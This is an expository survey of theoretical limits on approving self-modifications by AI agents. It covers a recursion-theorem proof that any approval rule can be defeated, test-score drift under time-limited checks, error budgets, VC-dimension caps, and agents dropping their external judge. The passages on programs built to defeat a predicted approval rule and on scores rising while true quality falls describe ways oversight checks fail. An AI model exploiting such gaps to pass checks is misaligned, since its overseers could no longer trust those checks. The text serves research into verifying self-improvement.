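1. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$.
2. For any program $e$, let $f(e)$ be the program that calculates $V(p,e)$, then outputs 0 if $V$ accepts $e$ and 1 if $V$ rejects it. Writing $f(e)$ is a mechanical matter of inserting the text of $e$ into a template.
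3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program $q$ that behaves exactly like $f(q)$. It outputs 0 if $V$ accepts $q$ and 1 if $V$ rejects $q$.
4. If $V$ accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$ and $V$ has accepted a change that is no improvement. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $J(q) = 1$ and $V$ has rejected a real one.

Either way $V$ is wrong about $q$, so no such rule exists. The same construction works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program is better than another.

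The theorem still applies if the rule flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, because a deterministic program could work through all the possible coin flips and take the majority answer, and the theorem covers that program. Keeping the rule secret makes $q$ harder to find, but $q$ still exists. Having the rule pick one improvement from a list of proposals, instead of judging each one, also fails, because the list can contain one program that outputs 0 if the rule picks it and 1 otherwise, with copies of $p$ in every other place.

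An approval rule can easily meet one half of the requirement, either by rejecting every change, which prevents false acceptances, or by accepting every change, which prevents missed improvements. A Gödel machine with true axioms also never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues point out that it must miss infinitely many real ones. This is because a program can list every change that has a proof, but listing every real improvement would involve recognising every program that runs forever, which no program can do.

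The theorem concerns only the worst case over all possible programs, and the program $q$ that defeats the rule has to run the rule inside itself. A rule could still be right about every change that a particular editor will propose, or every change of some restricted kind. The theorem also does not apply to a rule that consults a person, since such a rule is not a program. The theorem matters most when the proposer can predict the approval rule, as a coding agent can if it has seen the tests.

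### Limited tests, and how the score can drift

The guarantee holds again if the rule judges programs only by what they do within a fixed time. Let $J_T(p) = 1$ if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and consider only the first $B$ proposals, each of which the proposer must produce within a set time. The rule can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and return the first that scores higher than the current program. It always finishes, returns only higher-scoring programs, and finds one if the $B$ proposals include one.

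The earlier argument fails here because $q$ would have to run the whole rule before answering. The rule takes more than $T$ steps, so $q$ runs out of time and scores 0 whatever the rule decides.

This guarantee covers the test score and not the quality that the test is meant to measure. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which the first rises at every step while the second falls. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

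| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too late | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each new version answers one more task quickly and gives up on another that its predecessor would have solved slowly. The test counts only the quick answers in the first column, so every change passes. The true score, which also counts late answers, falls from 6 to 3. The same construction works for any even number of tasks. The first version solves all of them but none in time, and the last solves only half, all within the limit.

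No program in this chain refers to itself or tries to deceive the test. The chain is artificial, and the result does not show how often such drift happens in practice. It does show that a correct decision at every step is not enough when the test leaves something out. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example but would not help if the test omitted something other than slow answers, such as security.

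### An error budget for repeated tests

The bounded rule also assumes that the test score is exact. Real scores come from a sample of tasks, so an agent that makes hundreds of comparisons will sometimes accept a change that was merely lucky. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues limits this risk over the agent's whole life. The designer chooses a total error probability $\delta$. Before the $k$th confirmation test, the machine sets aside a part of it, $\alpha_k$, and it accepts the change only if a program that was no better would have passed with probability at most $\alpha_k$. One possible schedule is

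$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k = \delta$$

The probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most the sum of the probabilities of doing so on each test, which is at most $\delta$. This holds even if earlier results influence later proposals, as long as each test uses fresh evidence gathered after the machine has fixed the candidate. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test may have an error probability of 0.025 and the tenth only about 0.0005.

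An experiment with numerical integration programs shows why such a limit is useful. At one of two accuracy settings, a rule accepting any change that did better on eight sampled tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 per cent of its 40-round runs.

The price is the amount of evidence. For a simple test with a fixed sample, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired comparisons that is enough to detect a true improvement of size $\mu$ with probability $1-\beta$:

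$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2$$

By this formula, the machine needs about 2,400 comparisons to have a 90 per cent chance of accepting a 10-point improvement on the first test, and about 59,000 for a 2-point improvement. Other tests can work with fewer, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and the systems above often decided using 60. The machine may draw tasks repeatedly from a fixed pool, but its certificates then apply only to that pool.

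The theorem assumes that the measure of quality never changes and that no modification can alter the tests or the record of the budget. It therefore does not cover an agent that may rewrite everything, as a Gödel machine largely can. It also does not guarantee that the machine will accept any change, or account for how a change affects the agent's later chances to improve. If the tests omit something important, performance may gradually decline even though every certificate is correct. So far, the demonstration on a learning system is a small run on images, in which the machine accepted one change and rejected the next.

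### Agents that enlarge their own hypothesis space

Some changes let an agent represent more hypotheses, which can make its evidence less informative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that learns to classify examples and may replace the set of rules it chooses from. The paper measures the size of such a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

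Their theorem concerns the guarantee that, with enough examples, the agent will very probably do almost as well as the best rule available to it, wherever the examples come from. This guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of the set of all rules the agent could ever reach stays below some fixed limit.

In one of their examples, the agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility on the evidence so far. Polynomials of degree $d$ have VC dimension $d+1$, so once the degree reaches 999, the agent can fit any labels on 1,000 different numbers, even labels from coin flips. A perfect fit on those numbers is then no evidence that the agent will classify new ones correctly.

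If the reachable rules can label 2,000 examples in every way and the agent has seen 1,000 of them, what it has seen is compatible with every labelling of the rest. Averaged over those labellings, it gets half of the unseen examples wrong, so its average error over all 2,000 is at least a quarter. If the VC dimension is unlimited, the same problem arises for every sample size.

Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate approval rule. The agent accepts a change only if its error on separate validation data falls by a set margin and the VC dimension of its new set of rules stays within a cap that depends on the amount of data. The cap has to apply to all reachable rules together. An agent that keeps only one rule at a time always has a VC dimension of zero, but if it can switch to any rule, the VC dimension of all the rules it can reach has no limit.

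The assumptions exclude most of the agents in the earlier theories. The examples must be independent draws from one unchanging source, so the agent's actions cannot influence what it sees, and the main analysis allows only one kind of change at a time. An agent that loses the guarantee may also still be able to learn. Large neural networks can fit random labels and still predict well on real data, because real data are not the worst case.

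In principle, the condition always holds for an agent with limited memory. If its code has at most $L$ bits, there are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ possible programs. Labelling $n$ examples in every possible way takes $2^n$ different programs, so the VC dimension is at most $L$. But with one megabyte of editable code, that bound is about 8 million, and the guarantee could require millions of test tasks. Its usefulness to a bounded agent therefore depends on how large the limit is compared with the agent's data.

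### When an agent can do without its teacher

An agent that improves with the help of an outside judge might later work without one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (May 2026) examines when the agent can do so and still be guaranteed to be right about every future case. This depends on the information the agent has about the possible rules.

Suppose the teacher classifies whole numbers by a rule that uses some of their last three binary digits. The rule gives 1 if an odd number of the digits it uses are 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and receives the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. One uses the last two digits and the other uses only the first of the three, and they disagree about the number 1. The third question added no information, because under any such rule the answers for 3 and 5 determine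 the answer for 6. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, the three answers determine the rule for all numbers, and the agent can dismiss the teacher.

In the worst case, the agent needs as many answers as there are independent features, whatever method it uses. It can rewrite the program that chooses its questions, as long as a protected check rejects questions whose answers the agent could already work out.

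The difficulty is that no program can always determine from the code of an arbitrary feature how many independent features there are, even when the only possible answers are zero and one. For example, a feature could be 1 for the number $n$ if a certain other program halts within $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. This feature is always 0 exactly when that program never halts, so a method that could always count the independent features would solve the halting problem. Someone therefore has to supply the count and a reason to believe it, which is easy for the three binary digits.

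The positive result assumes that the teacher never errs and that the true rule belongs to a known family, which is a strong form of the grain-of-truth assumption. Few real judges of an agent's work would meet these conditions. The negative result rules out only a method that works for all programs.

An agent that accepts a small risk of error can dismiss its teacher without reaching certainty. In an experiment where only 1 per cent of inputs came from the full range of cases, an agent using a statistical rule that allowed a 2 per cent error rate dismissed the teacher in 91 per cent of trials, with an average error of about 0.3 per cent. When the rule required certainty and the agent took inputs as they came, it dismissed the teacher in only 5 per cent of trials, because the cases it needed seldom appeared. When the agent knew the features and could choose its own questions, it reached certainty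 every time.
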